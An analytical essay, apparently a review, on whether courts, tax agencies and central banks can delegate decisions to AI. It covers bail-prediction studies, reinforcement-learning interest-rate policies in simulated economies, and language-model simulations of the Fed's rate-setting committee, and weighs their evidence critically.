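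One problem with these estimates is that nobody knows whether the defendants who stayed in jail would have come back to court. Judges also see things that are not in the file, such as how the defendant behaves or whether family members came to the hearing. If judges jail people partly because of these signs, the jailed are riskier than released people with identical files, and a program trained on the released will underestimate the risk of releasing them. Both headline figures involve releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so the team had to estimate how those people would have behaved, based on released defendants with similar files.

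As a check, the researchers used the fact that some judges are stricter than others and that the courts assigned cases to them more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants on average. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers know the outcomes of all 90 whom the lenient judges released. They have the program pick the ten riskiest of these to jail, then compare missed court dates among the remaining 80 with those among the 80 whom the strict judges released. This comparison doesn't require guessing what anyone who stayed in jail would have done. Defendants released under the program's choices still missed far fewer court dates, because the strict judges had not picked their extra detainees from among the riskiest defendants.

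The study also gives some evidence that people are inconsistent. The researchers built a second model to predict what judges would do, and following its predictions would have given better results than the judges' actual decisions. This suggests that when judges departed from their usual practice, they were mostly reacting to things unrelated to risk.

Later work supports the finding that judges make avoidable mistakes, but is less encouraging about courts' use of algorithms. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, used weaker assumptions and estimated that at least a fifth of New York City judges made systematic errors about risk. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation and found that nine in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overruled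 it, while the rest did better.

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) reported that when Kentucky required judges to consult a risk score, releases rose only slightly and the judges gradually returned to their old habits. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found that showing judges a risk score did not make their decisions more accurate, and that relying on the score alone would have made them less accurate. Courts in many states use that score, which adds up points for nine facts about a defendant and is much cruder than the New York program. The New York results therefore show what a system fitted to a large body of local data might do, and courts should not expect the same from just any product sold as risk assessment.

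The New York bail study is good evidence that officials misjudge risk when they make the same kind of prediction over and over, but it is much weaker evidence about interest rates. The researchers had hundreds of thousands of cases, assigned by chance to many judges. The United States has one economy and one committee setting interest rates, with about 240 scheduled decisions in thirty years, so economists can't observe what a different rate would have done under the same conditions. Inflation also depends partly on what people expect the central bank to do, whereas a defendant's chance of turning up in court depends very little on which program the court uses.

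### Six criteria for choosing what to delegate

*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) gives six criteria for deciding where a financial authority can use AI. In *Artificial intelligence and financial stability*, Danielsson phrases them as questions about whether there is enough data, the rules are immutable, the objectives are clear, the authority decides on its own, responsibility for mistakes can be attributed, and mistakes would be catastrophic.

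The questions are based on a contrast with chess, where the rules never change, winning has an exact definition, and a program can generate its own practice games. The less a decision resembles chess, the less Danielsson expects AI to outperform people.

Danielsson and Uthemann rated seven groups of tasks, including routine bank supervision and the handling of global financial crises. They did not rate tax audits, bail or interest rates, so the entries below apply their criteria to those three.

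| Decision | Enough data? | Fixed rules? | Clear objective? | Who decides? | Clear responsibility? | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tax returns to audit | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | One agency | Yes | Small |
| Routine bank supervision | Yes | Yes | Mostly | One authority | Yes | Moderate |
| Bail | Yes, but only for people released | Mostly | Where the law names one risk | One judge | Yes | Severe for the person, limited for the public |
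| Setting interest rates in calm times | A few hundred decisions | Partly | Partly | A committee | Yes, by recorded vote | Moderate, and partly correctable at the next meeting |
| Rescues in a financial crisis | Very little | No | No | Several authorities and ministers | Often not | Very severe |

Routine bank supervision suits a learning system because banks report huge amounts of data, the rules seldom change between decisions, and an authority can usually correct its mistakes. Crisis rescues are poorly suited on all three counts. They are rare, and the people in charge often work out what they want only as the crisis unfolds. Danielsson and Uthemann give the example of Sweden in 1992, when the central bank came up with the idea of splitting failing banks into a good bank and a bad one. Governments sometimes change the law during a rescue, as Switzerland did for Credit Suisse in 2023. A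 rescue also redistributes a great deal of wealth, and Danielsson argues that this requires a democratic legitimacy that AI does not have.

Rate setting in calm times falls in between. In his article on AI as a central banker, Danielsson puts recommendations based on something like Taylor's formula in the middle of his scale, and says that AI may come to do this work better than the staff economists who now do it. Economists have studied ordinary rate decisions for decades with standard methods, so a system has a lot to learn from. Sheard's description, "tailor-made", goes further than these ratings allow, mainly because he counts the goals as clear, although the statute does not specify how much unemployment the Fed should accept to bring inflation down faster.

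### Disputes about the criteria

An objective can meet the criterion of being clear enough to program and still be the wrong one. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith, Hertz and colleagues, 2023) found that the US tax agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, although it did not use race in choosing whom to audit. Part of the reason was what the agency was looking for. The researchers modeled two clear objectives. A program that looked for the most unpaid tax did not pick out Black taxpayers at higher rates, but one that looked for wrongly claimed tax credits tended to.

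Mistakes can also do a lot of harm even when each decision has small stakes, as with audits. One wrong audit is a nuisance, but a single program makes the same mistake in every similar case, and the harm can add up before anyone notices. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves warn that when an authority relies on one system, its errors become systemic.

The criterion about who decides seems the weakest. New Zealand's central bank governor set interest rates alone until 2019, when a committee took over. By this criterion, setting rates became less suitable for a machine that year, though the economics had not changed. Danielsson defends the criterion by arguing that people with different backgrounds make sturdier decisions together than a single AI with one picture of the world. That is a reason to value committees, but a central bank could also run several systems trained on different data, which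 Danielsson and Uthemann recommend for other purposes. In 2023 Danielsson wrote that no current or envisioned AI could reach decisions by group consensus. Researchers have since had language models debate and vote as a committee, though several copies of one model would not bring the independent views he wanted.

A more basic objection is that the criteria describe how hard a decision is for anyone, including people. Danielsson and Uthemann concede that scarce data and shifting objectives also frustrate human regulators. A low rating therefore does not prove that officials would do better, but it does mean there will be little evidence either way. In a financial crisis, that is a good reason to leave the decision with people whom voters can remove.

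The criteria expose a difficulty in the case for delegating interest rate decisions. Danielsson puts rapidly rising inflation at the far end of his scale, together with financial crises. He thinks a central banker might face such an event once in a career, and that people still handle it better than learning systems do. Inflation rose rapidly in 2021 and 2022, and supporters of delegation cite that episode as proof that people should give up the job. If Danielsson is right, a learning system would be most useful in the years when the committee was already doing reasonably well.

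A central bank could use the system in calm times and take back control when trouble starts, but someone would have to notice that trouble had started. For most of 2021 the Fed described the rise in inflation as largely transitory, so under such an arrangement it would probably have kept using the system.

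## Interest-rate policies learned by trial and error in a simulated economy

Researchers who train an interest-rate policy by reinforcement learning first estimate a simulated economy from past data. Since 2021, several studies have reported that a policy learned this way beat the Taylor rule, and in one case the Fed's record. The value of these results depends mostly on the simulated economies, some of which behave strangely.

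### The decision problem in symbols

Flak (2025), in *Teaching an Artificial Central Bank to Conduct Monetary Policy*, a draft paper from the University of St. Gallen, writes the problem in a general form. The central bank wants the policy μ that makes its expected total loss as small as possible:

E[L₁ + βL₂ + β²L₃ + …]

Two equations describe what it has to work with:

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, iₜ, wₜ₊₁)

iₜ = μ(oₜ)

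F is the set of equations that compute the simulated economy's next-quarter state from this quarter's state s (inflation, the output gap and so on), the interest rate i and random shocks w. The policy μ sets the interest rate based on o, the part of the state that the bank can observe. L is the loss in each quarter, the negative of the reward. The discount factor β is usually 0.99 per quarter, so a loss ten years away counts about two-thirds as much as a loss today.

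If F is linear, the loss is quadratic and the interest rate has no lower limit, standard control theory gives the best policy directly, so, as Flak points out, nobody would need reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning becomes useful when the economy is nonlinear, for example because the rate cannot go below zero. The program can learn from many runs of the simulation, without being given the equations in F and without anyone working out the probability of every possible future.

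### From past data to a learned policy

Hinterlang and Tänzer, economists at the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank) and Goethe University, published the first experiment of this kind in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning* (2021). They used US data from the third quarter of 1987, when Alan Greenspan became Fed chairman, to the second quarter of 2007. They stopped before the financial crisis because the Fed began buying bonds on a large scale during the crisis, and their program could only set the interest rate.

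They began by estimating one equation for the output gap and one for inflation. In the linear version, the first is

yₜ = 0.38 + 0.91yₜ₋₁ − 0.14πₜ₋₁ + 0.27iₜ₋₁ − 0.29iₜ₋₂ + shock

Oddly, if the central bank in the simulated economy raises the interest rate by one point for a single quarter, output is 0.27 points higher in the next quarter and only about 0.04 points lower in the one after. This is probably because the Fed tended to raise rates when it expected the economy to strengthen, and the fitted equation does not separate that tendency from the effect of the rate itself. In the inflation equation, the direct effect of the rate is −0.01, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A program that sets the interest rate therefore has very little control over this economy.

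In a second version, Hinterlang and Tänzer replaced both equations with small neural networks, which let the effect of one variable depend on the level of another. The networks fitted the data better, cutting the average squared error by a quarter overall and by almost half for inflation. But in these networks, a higher interest rate raises inflation when output is below its sustainable level, which contradicts ordinary economics. Hinterlang and Tänzer suggest that the unusual shape of the inflation equation may come from the 1990s, when inflation fell while output was recovering, partly because computers became cheaper.

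Next they defined what the program would observe, do and receive. It observed inflation and the output gap, in some versions with the previous quarter's values as well. Its action was an interest rate of zero or more. Its reward, measured in the following quarter, was

r = −0.5(π − 2)² − 0.5y²

with a heavy extra penalty whenever inflation or output missed its target by more than two points.

Training uses two networks, an actor that turns the observations into an interest rate and a critic that estimates the total future reward from setting a given rate in a given state. Each run starts from the inflation and output gap of a randomly chosen historical quarter. The program adds random noise to the actor's rate so that it also tries other rates. The equations produce the next quarter's values, and the program stores the result. It then draws 64 stored results at random and uses them to make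 the critic's estimates more accurate and to shift the actor towards rates with high estimated rewards. A run ends when inflation and output are both within 0.3 points of target, or after 50 quarters.

Hinterlang and Tänzer did 500 runs for each network design and saved policies along the way. They then chose the saved policy under which the economy would settle closest to its targets.

If the actor is linear, the result is a formula that anyone can compare with Taylor's.

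| Formula | Rate | With inflation at 3 and an output gap of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor rule | 1 + 1.5π + 0.5y | 4.5 percent |
| Learned in the linear economy | 1.14 + 2.54π + 0.42y | 7.9 percent |
| Learned in the neural-network economy | 0.86 + 1.35π + 0.78y | 3.4 percent |

The two learned formulas differ by more than four percentage points because each was trained in a simulated economy described by a different kind of equation. The eighty quarters of data, the reward and the training method were the same. A central bank that wanted to use one of the formulas would first have to decide which simulated economy it considered more accurate.

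### Beating the Fed inside the model

Hinterlang and Tänzer scored the policies by simulating the years 1987 to 2007. They fed each simulated economy the shocks that its equations implied for those years, but replaced the Fed's interest rate with the one each policy would have chosen. The loss is half the average squared deviation of inflation from its target plus half the average squared output gap. For the learned policies, the table gives the better of two versions.

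| Policy | Loss in the linear economy | Loss in the neural-network economy |
|---|---|---|
| The Fed's actual decisions | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Taylor rule | 1.96 | 7.36 |
| Balanced-approach rule | 2.21 | 1.29 |
| Learned formula | 1.80 | 1.18 |
| Learned neural network | – | 1.04 |

In the neural-network economy, the learned formulas reduced the loss by over 35 percent compared with the Fed's actual decisions, and the learned networks reduced it by over 43 percent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports the same figures from a revised 2024 version of the paper. In the linear economy, where the interest rate has little effect on anything, the best learned formula reduced the loss by only 6 percent.

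Most of the large improvement did not require a learning system. The balanced-approach rule, which economists wrote by hand, is Taylor's formula with the weight on the output gap doubled. In the neural-network economy, it reduced the loss by 32 percent, about 70 percent of the reduction the best learned policy achieved.

The Taylor rule scores very poorly in that economy because raising interest rates there increases inflation, the reverse of the usual relation. Around 1990 in the replay, inflation was about 3 percent and output was about 2 percent below its sustainable level. The Taylor rule set a higher rate than the balanced-approach rule did. The higher rate pushed inflation up, and the higher inflation then pushed output down further. Training rewards a policy for avoiding this effect, but that helps a real central bank only if the real economy behaves the same way.

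The comparison also assumes that the estimated equations stay the same whatever policy the central bank follows, although people may change their behaviour when policy changes (the Lucas critique). Hinterlang and Tänzer expect this effect to be small, because the Fed was already aiming at low inflation throughout the period. They also estimated the equations, trained the policies and scored them on the same twenty years, so the replay does not test how the policies would perform in later years. They present the results as a demonstration that the method works, not as a criticism of the Fed.

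The policy with the lowest loss also has a worrying feature. When inflation is above target, it sets a lower rate if output is well above its sustainable level, though a central bank would normally want a higher one. According to the paper, the program may never have encountered such conditions in training, since inflation in the data never went above 4.2 percent. A central bank would have needed this part of the policy in 2022, when inflation was high and jobs were plentiful.

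### Smaller wins and noisy scores

Flak's results are more modest and in some ways more convincing. Flak first tried the method in a simplified economy where the best possible policy is known. The learned policy's typical inflation miss was within 0.2 percent of the best achievable, while the Taylor rule's was 2.7 percent larger. So the training method finds good policies, at least when the economy is simple and the program can train for ten million simulated quarters.

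The full version, fitted to US data from 1969 to 2024, adds a floor of zero on the interest rate, a penalty for large changes in it, and a neutral rate that drifts. Public expectations depend on the central bank's record. When inflation is above 2 percent, people expect much of it to continue, and when it is below, they mostly expect it to return to target. The learned policy's losses were 10 to 50 percent lower than those of standard Taylor rules, depending on the setting.

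In the main comparison the reduction was about 11 percent, even though the Taylor rule used the true neutral rate and the learned policy had no information about it. But nearly all of this gain came from smoother interest rates, which the Taylor rule is not designed to provide. On inflation and output alone, the learned policy did only about 0.5 percent better. Flak adds that nobody had tuned the Taylor rule's coefficients to the simulated economy, whereas training had fitted the learned policy to it.

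The program also performed much worse when it was not given the neutral rate and the output gap, which a real central bank can only estimate. Removing the neutral rate raised its loss by about 20 percent, and removing the output gap as well roughly doubled it.

*Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (Wang, Feinstein and Chen, 2025) compared nine learning methods in a linear economy fitted to US data from 1955 to 2025. Each test lasted up to 80 quarters. In the standard setup, the program could raise or lower the interest rate by half a percentage point each quarter, or leave it unchanged. It could therefore have raised the rate by at most two points in 2022, when the Fed raised it by more than four.

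The simplest method did best. Tabular Q-learning divides the possible states of the economy into boxes, 1,512 of them here, and keeps a table with one number for each combination of box and action. The number, Q, estimates the total future reward from taking that action in that state. After each quarter the program updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.1[r + 0.99 max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here a is the action, r is the reward just received and s′ is the new state. The expression in brackets is the difference between the new estimate, which includes one more quarter of data, and the old one. The program moves the old estimate a tenth of the way towards the new one. During training it picks the action with the highest Q nine times out of ten and a random action otherwise.

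Scores are negative, so closer to zero is better.

| Method | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning | −615.13 | 309.58 |
| Deep Q-network (a neural network in place of the table) | −681.46 | 438.20 |
| Taylor rule | −682.65 | 501.93 |
| Never changing the rate | −715.20 | 408.66 |
| SARSA (a close relative of Q-learning) | −786.23 | 447.11 |

The paper gives the winning score as −615.13 ± 309.58. The second number measures how much the score varied from one test to the next, not the margin of error on the average. The scores varied mostly because some simulated economies had worse luck than others.

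Comparing the averages also requires the number of tests, which was between 100 and 200. If the tests were independent, the difference of 67.5 between Q-learning and the Taylor rule is between 1.1 and 1.6 times its standard error, and researchers usually want about 2 before they call a difference real. Wang and colleagues calculate that the difference between Q-learning and the deep Q-network is negligible, although elsewhere they write that Q-learning significantly outperformed the other methods. When scores are noisy, the best of several also tends to overstate how well that method performs.

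The scores therefore support only the weaker conclusion that a simple table did about as well as more elaborate methods. The table's smaller standard deviation suggests that it had fewer disastrous runs than the Taylor rule, and a central bank might care more about avoiding those than about the average score. Rawat cites the study as evidence that simple methods compete with or beat deep learning on macroeconomic problems, but the scores don't show that they beat it.

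The Taylor rule's lead over keeping the rate constant is even less certain, at 0.5 to 0.7 standard errors. One explanation is that the interest rate has little effect in this simulated economy, as in Hinterlang and Tänzer's linear one. If so, the experiment is a poor test of any interest-rate policy.

### When other people in the economy learn too

Rawat notes that few results in this young field have been independently replicated. In a 2025 study, one of the later ones in Rawat's survey, Khundadze and Semmler trained a program to manage inflation, output and debt in a simplified eurozone with a northern and a southern bloc. They compared it with a method that works out a new plan from the model's equations every period, which is a stronger benchmark than the Taylor rule. The learned policy did as well or better on average, and coped better when shocks hit the two blocs differently. The program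 also learned to transfer money between the blocs, which a central bank would need a political mandate to do.

In the experiments above, only the policymaker learned. The AI Economist, a 2022 project by Zheng and colleagues that Rawat also covers, trained a simulated government to set taxes while simulated workers learned how to respond. In one small simulated world, the learned taxes scored 8 percent higher on a measure of welfare than those from a standard economic formula. The skilled workers learned to avoid some of the tax by shifting income between periods. Training both sides at once was unstable, so the researchers first trained the workers under random taxes and then let the government learn.

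Researchers also use reinforcement learning to model only the public, and this work is easily mistaken for evidence about automated central banking. In *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model* (Chen, Cont and colleagues, 2025), a Bank of England working paper, a household learns how much to spend, save and work, while the central bank follows a fixed rule. The paper is about how people might come to understand an economy. It does not test whether a program can set interest rates, although Rawat discusses an earlier version under policy design.

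The household in that model took about 750,000 simulated quarters to learn the behaviour that economists would call rational, and then drifted away from it. Chen and colleagues could prevent the drift only by stopping the learning once the household had reached that behaviour. They suggest that real households would learn faster because they learn from one another. Still, training a central bank among simulated people who adapt to its decisions is likely to be slow and fragile.

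### Testing a policy outside its training model

Training searches for whatever earns the most reward under the simulator's equations, including any mistakes in them. If the equations wrongly imply that higher rates cause inflation in a weak economy, training will favour a policy that takes advantage of this, and its score will go up. The Taylor rule has no such opportunity, because Taylor fixed its coefficients long before anyone built the simulator. A win over the Taylor rule in the training economy therefore shows that the program optimised well against that model. Wang and colleagues say much the same about their own results. (Rawat describes their tests as using a held-out period, but the paper says that training and evaluation took place in the same estimated model.)

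The designer's judgement also affects the result. In Flak's early runs, the program learned to keep inflation above target as insurance against deflation, because it could not cut interest rates below zero. Flak thought this unrealistic and changed the simulated economy so that the public's inflation expectations would be steadier when inflation was low. Surveys support this change, since they show that people rarely expect prices to fall. But if a designer adjusts the simulated economy until the learned policy looks sensible, the designer can no longer treat that policy as an independent finding.

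It may not be possible to tell from past data which simulator is right. Flak's nonlinear equation for expectations had a squared error only about 1 percent lower than a straight line's, yet Flak notes that it has major implications for the best policy.

Comparing a learned policy with the Fed's record also does little to show whether the policy is better. Hinterlang and Tänzer gave their policies the actual data up to 2019, and all of them would have raised rates from zero before the Fed did in December 2015, but this doesn't show which was right. Flak reports that the learned policy's rates had a correlation of 0.87 with the Fed's decisions, against 0.77 for the Taylor rule. The correlation measures only resemblance to the Fed, and some of that resemblance may come from giving the program the previous interest rate, which the Taylor rule does not use.

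The best available test of a policy is to run it in economic models that were not used to train it. Hinterlang and Tänzer ran their learned formulas in eleven published models, most of which include people who anticipate the central bank's rule. A figure under 1 in the last column below means that inflation and output were steadier on average than under the Taylor rule.

| Learned formula | Loss in its training economy | Variability in eleven other models (Taylor rule = 1) |
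|---|---|---|
| Linear economy, current data only | 1.80 | 0.88 |
| Linear economy, with the previous quarter | 1.87 | 0.79 |
| Neural-network economy, current data only | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Neural-network economy, with the previous quarter | 1.24 | 0.81 |

Three of the four formulas did better than the Taylor rule in the other models, so some of what the program learned was useful outside the training economies. But in each training economy, the formula with the lower loss did worse in the other models. The one that had scored best, with a loss of 1.18, did worse than the Taylor rule. A hand-written rule that responds more strongly to inflation than Taylor's scored 0.85, not far behind the best learned formulas.

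The neural-network policies that produced the 43 percent improvement have not been tested this way. The eleven models require linear rules, so Hinterlang and Tänzer left out the nonlinear policies and suggested that future research check them.

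## Language models that imitate a rate-setting committee

Since 2024, several research teams have had language models act out meetings of the FOMC, the Fed's rate-setting committee. They measure success mainly by how often the simulated committee reaches the same decision as the real one. The best simulations do so at about nine meetings in ten. Blockworks' *SimFOMC* concluded that one of them was ready to replace the committee, but predicting the committee's decisions is a different task from working out what it should decide.

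### Matching the Fed and improving on it

A perfect imitator would have set the same rates as the Fed, so inflation and unemployment would have turned out the same. A better policy would have to differ from the Fed's at some meetings, and each difference would lower the score of a simulation judged on matching the Fed. The policies in the previous section had a reward to maximise, so they could in principle outperform the Fed.

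The simulation that Blockworks praised has this problem. Its first version, described in *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2025), covered a single meeting. An expanded version (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) covered 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026. It got the direction right at every meeting in 2021 by leaving the rate near zero all year while inflation climbed above 5 percent. For January 2022 it produced a rate of 0.42 percent, in effect a quarter-point rise, seven weeks before the Fed began raising rates. An earlier rise might well have been the better policy, but January 2022 counts as one of the simulation's twelve largest errors.

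At a European Central Bank conference in March 2026, Kazinnik and Sinclair presented the agents as a way to study who influences whom on a committee, not as replacements for its members.

### How a simulated meeting works

In these studies, an agent is a copy of a language model with its own instructions. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024), an early example, used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to replay the eight meetings of 2018. An economist agent read the Fed's regional survey and a staff briefing and wrote three policy options, and a legal agent commented on them before the vote. The voting agents, whose personas were based on real members' careers and past speeches, formed private views, presented them, debated in fifteen turns and voted.

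MiniFed matched six of the eight decisions. The Fed alternated between holding and raising rates that year, starting with a hold, so guessing that pattern would have matched all eight. Nobody could have used MiniFed to forecast the meetings, because it relies on the staff briefing, which the Fed keeps secret for five years.

Kazinnik and Sinclair's expanded version has twelve agents, one for each voting member, and runs on the larger GPT-4o. George Washington University's *Faux Fed, Real Stakes* lists speeches, voting records, biographies and communication styles among the sources for the personas. A persona can go out of date quickly. In April 2026, Kevin Warsh's persona described an inflation hawk who thought current conditions warranted rate cuts. In September he voted for a rise, the first rate change of his chairmanship, as Irwin (2026) reported in *Fed raises rates a quarter point in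 first move of Warsh era*.

Each agent also receives economic data as first published, the committee's last statement, regional reports and recent news. It returns a recommended rate, its reasons and a confidence score c between 0 and 1. The program turns the score into a spread around the recommended rate:

σ = 25 × (1 − c)/c basis points

A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. A member with a confidence of 0.5 has a spread of 25 basis points, and one with a confidence of 0.8 has a spread of 6.25 basis points. Suppose both favour 3.5 percent and hear an argument for 4 percent that also has a spread of 25 basis points. The standard formula for combining uncertain estimates weights each by the inverse square of its spread, so the first member moves to 3.75 percent and the second only to about 3.53 percent. In practice, the members' confidence scores hardly differ. For the April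 2026 meeting, all twelve had average confidence between 0.80 and 0.85.

The agents then speak in two rounds, as the Fed's members do. Junior members speak first, and nobody names a rate until the second round. The chair then proposes a rate and the members vote. If half or more dissent, the outcome is the median of their preferred rates. Kazinnik and Sinclair set the threshold for dissent to make it about as frequent as in the Fed's history, so the usual amount of dissent is an assumption of the model.

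Before each of the 218 meetings, they reset the simulation to the actual interest rate, so errors could not build up.

| Method | Average error (basis points) | Right direction | Average error when the Fed changed the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated debate and vote | 8.3 | 90.8% | 12.8 |
| Same opinions, combined by a formula | 7.5 | 93.1% | 13.6 |
| No change | 12.6 | 66.1% | 37.0 |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 28.4% | 35.0 |

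The agents' debate did not make the forecasts more accurate, but real debates may contain more information. In *Reading the Room with AI*, Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026) found that disagreement recorded in the Fed's minutes but absent from the vote improved forecasts of economic growth by 4 to 6 percent, even after allowing for forecasts by professionals, the Fed's staff and the committee. One likely reason is that real members have private knowledge, such as what local executives have told them, whereas the agents draw on public sources.

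### Political pressure and dissent

The 2025 version simulated the July 2025 meeting, when the Fed's range was 4.25 to 4.5 percent. Without political pressure, the agents all agreed on 4.42 percent, which left the range unchanged. The real committee also left it unchanged, but Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman voted for a cut.

Kazinnik and Sinclair then added pressure from the White House for lower rates. They weakened the chair, tilted his proposal downwards, and made it harder for members to dissent in favour of higher rates. They also moved the simulated Waller towards lower rates because he was a candidate to be the next chair. The average outcome barely changed, at 4.38 percent, but 88 percent of the simulated meetings now had a dissent. Waller was the dissenter, largely because the instructions had given him a reason to favour a cut. Adding a downward revision to the jobs figures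 lowered the average to 4.30 percent, still inside the existing range.

The 2026 version separated private pressure from public pressure. In a simulated July 2026 meeting, the president demanded a rate of 2.625 percent, one percentage point below the prevailing rate. When the pressure reached only the chair, it had no effect. Even if the chair proposed the rate the president wanted, the other members voted it down and the outcome was 3.80 percent, compared with 3.81 percent with no pressure. This protection depends on the median rule, which the researchers wrote into the program.

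When every member knew of the demand, the rate fell by about 10 basis points, although the message contained no economic news. A public demand for a rise of one percentage point raised the rate by about 11 basis points. Kazinnik and Sinclair suggest that a public demand gives members a number to converge on. Another explanation is that language models move towards any number in their instructions. In either case, anyone who could get a number into the news could influence a language model that read the news before setting interest rates.

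Removing parts of the discussion raised dissent by about 40 percent, so the debate did help the agents agree.

Changing the personas affected the rate far more than changing the committee's goal. In a scenario with rising unemployment and stubborn inflation, Kazinnik and Sinclair replaced four of the twelve members with historical figures. The year-end rate was 168 basis points higher with four who favoured high rates than with four who favoured low ones. Telling the committee to target inflation alone during 2021 and 2022 raised the rate by only about 6 basis points per meeting. The researchers attribute this small effect partly to the agents imitating the Fed's habit of moving gradually. A government that installed such a system would therefore need to worry more about who wrote the personas than about how the goal was worded.

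### FedSight AI's fifteen out of sixteen

*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, presented in December 2025) reported an accuracy of 93.75 percent for the sixteen scheduled meetings of 2023 and 2024. The system also runs on GPT-4o. An analyst agent reads the chances of a rate rise or cut that market prices imply, an economist agent drafts three options, and three member agents debate and vote. Each member agent represents a type of official, such as a "regional pragmatist". In the most accurate version, the agents write at most thirty words for each step of their reasoning.

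The paper counts the share of meetings where the system got the outcome right, so 93.75 percent means 15 out of 16. The average error of 0.0156 percentage points confirms this, because multiplying it by 16 gives about 0.25, or one miss of a quarter point. Since the system got every direction right, the miss was probably the half-point cut in September 2024, the only change in the two years that wasn't a quarter point.

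Sixteen meetings are too few to measure accuracy precisely. The version of FedSight that used short drafts got 15 right, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 70 percent to nearly 100 percent. The two other versions got 14 right, so the paper's preference for short drafts is based on a difference of one meeting.

Simple alternatives also did better than the paper's comparisons suggest.

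| Method | Right direction, out of 16 | Right size as well |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 5 | – |
| No change | 9 | 9 |
| Random forest | 10 | – |
| Repeat the previous decision | 12 | 10 |
| FedSight AI, best version | 16 | 15 |
| Prediction market, day before | 16 | 16 |

Hou and colleagues compared FedSight with the regression and the random forest. The regression did worse than predicting no change every time, so beating it means little. FedSight clearly beat "no change", but not the market. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, studied Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. According to Fortune (2026), the outcome its traders thought most likely the day before each meeting was right every time from 2022 to June 2025. That includes the half-point cut, which Bloomberg's *Kalshi Fed Forecasts Are as Good as Wall Street's, Study Says*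 (2026) singled out as a case where the market beat the professionals.

The comparison slightly favours Kalshi, because FedSight's data stopped two days before each meeting. But FedSight's agents had market-implied probabilities in their briefing, so they may have added very little to what traders already knew. The paper does not report how the system performs without those probabilities.

Models score much lower on harder meetings. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa, 2025) tested seven agents running on GPT-4o mini on 60 meetings near turning points, when the decision differed from the ones before and after. The agents got 31 right, one more than predicting no change every time would have. They identified only 4 of the 15 cuts and predicted holds for the other 11. They had to decide two weeks before each meeting, without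 market prices.

### Recalling a decision and forecasting it

Text from 2023 includes news reports of the Fed's decisions in 2022, so a language model trained on it may recall the answer when a researcher asks it to "forecast" a 2022 meeting. This problem, called training-data leakage, can make a model look far more accurate on past events than it would be on future ones. In *ChatMacro* (2026), a San Francisco Fed paper that Kazinnik and Sinclair cite, Alam and colleagues found that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts seemed competitive in tests on past data but were inaccurate when the outcome was still unknown.

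All eight of MiniFed's meetings fall within the period covered by its model's training data. So do the first six of FedSight's sixteen, since GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023. Hou and colleagues argue that FedSight's agents reason from the briefing instead of remembering the decisions, but they did not test this. Their result holds up reasonably well without those six meetings. FedSight got at least nine of the remaining ten right, while always predicting "no change" would have gotten seven right.

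Kazinnik and Sinclair tested for leakage by asking GPT-4o to state each past decision from memory, without any economic data. It gave the correct rate change for 97.2 percent of the meetings. But the simulation did badly at some of the most famous meetings. It missed the emergency cut of March 2020 by 65.5 basis points, although GPT-4o had recalled that cut correctly. In 2022 it kept producing half-point rises when the Fed was raising rates by three-quarters of a point. The agents were evidently not just copying decisions from memory, though memory could still have brought their results closer to the actual decisions.

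The other remedy is to compare the model's accuracy on meetings before and after its training cut-off. In 2025, Anesti and colleagues similarly tested a model whose training data ended before Britain's 2022 inflation surge. Kazinnik and Sinclair found an average error of 8.2 basis points for the 196 meetings before the cut-off and 9.1 for the 22 after it, and they conclude that memory does not explain the results.

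This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the later meetings were easier to predict. The Fed changed the rate at only six of the 22, by half a point once and a quarter point five times. Predicting no change at every meeting would have missed by 8.0 basis points on average, slightly less than the simulation did. Before the cut-off, the same prediction would have missed by about 13.1 basis points, and the simulation was clearly more accurate. Its advantage in average error therefore disappeared once the model could no longer have read the outcomes. With 22 meetings this could be chance, but the test does not rule out leakage.

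Newer models are even harder to test fairly because their training data covers more recent meetings. The Fed holds only eight meetings a year, so the best model available usually has the fewest meetings outside its training data.

### Forecasts published before the decision

A forecast made before a meeting cannot draw on knowledge of the outcome. On 10 April 2026, Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded predictions for the rest of the year's meetings. For the first two, the simulation predicted a cut in April and a rise in June, but the Fed held both times. After correcting the program, they reran both meetings and got two holds, but by then they knew the outcomes. The 10 April predictions also implied a hold in July, which was right, and a rate of 3.75 percent for September and October, when the midpoint of the Fed's range was 3.875 percent. Starting with the July meeting, they planned to record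 a new forecast five to seven days before each meeting, along with prediction market odds.

Charles Fitzgerald, a blogger who wants a bot to run the Fed, asks current models what they would recommend rather than what they predict the Fed will do. He publishes the answers as decisions of a "Federal Agentic Market Committee" whose members are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Platformonomics' *Federal Reserve Issues Federal Agentic Market Committee Statement (October 2026)* (2026), published the day before the Fed's October decision, reports that ChatGPT and Claude recommended holding rates at 3¾–4 percent and Gemini recommended a rise.

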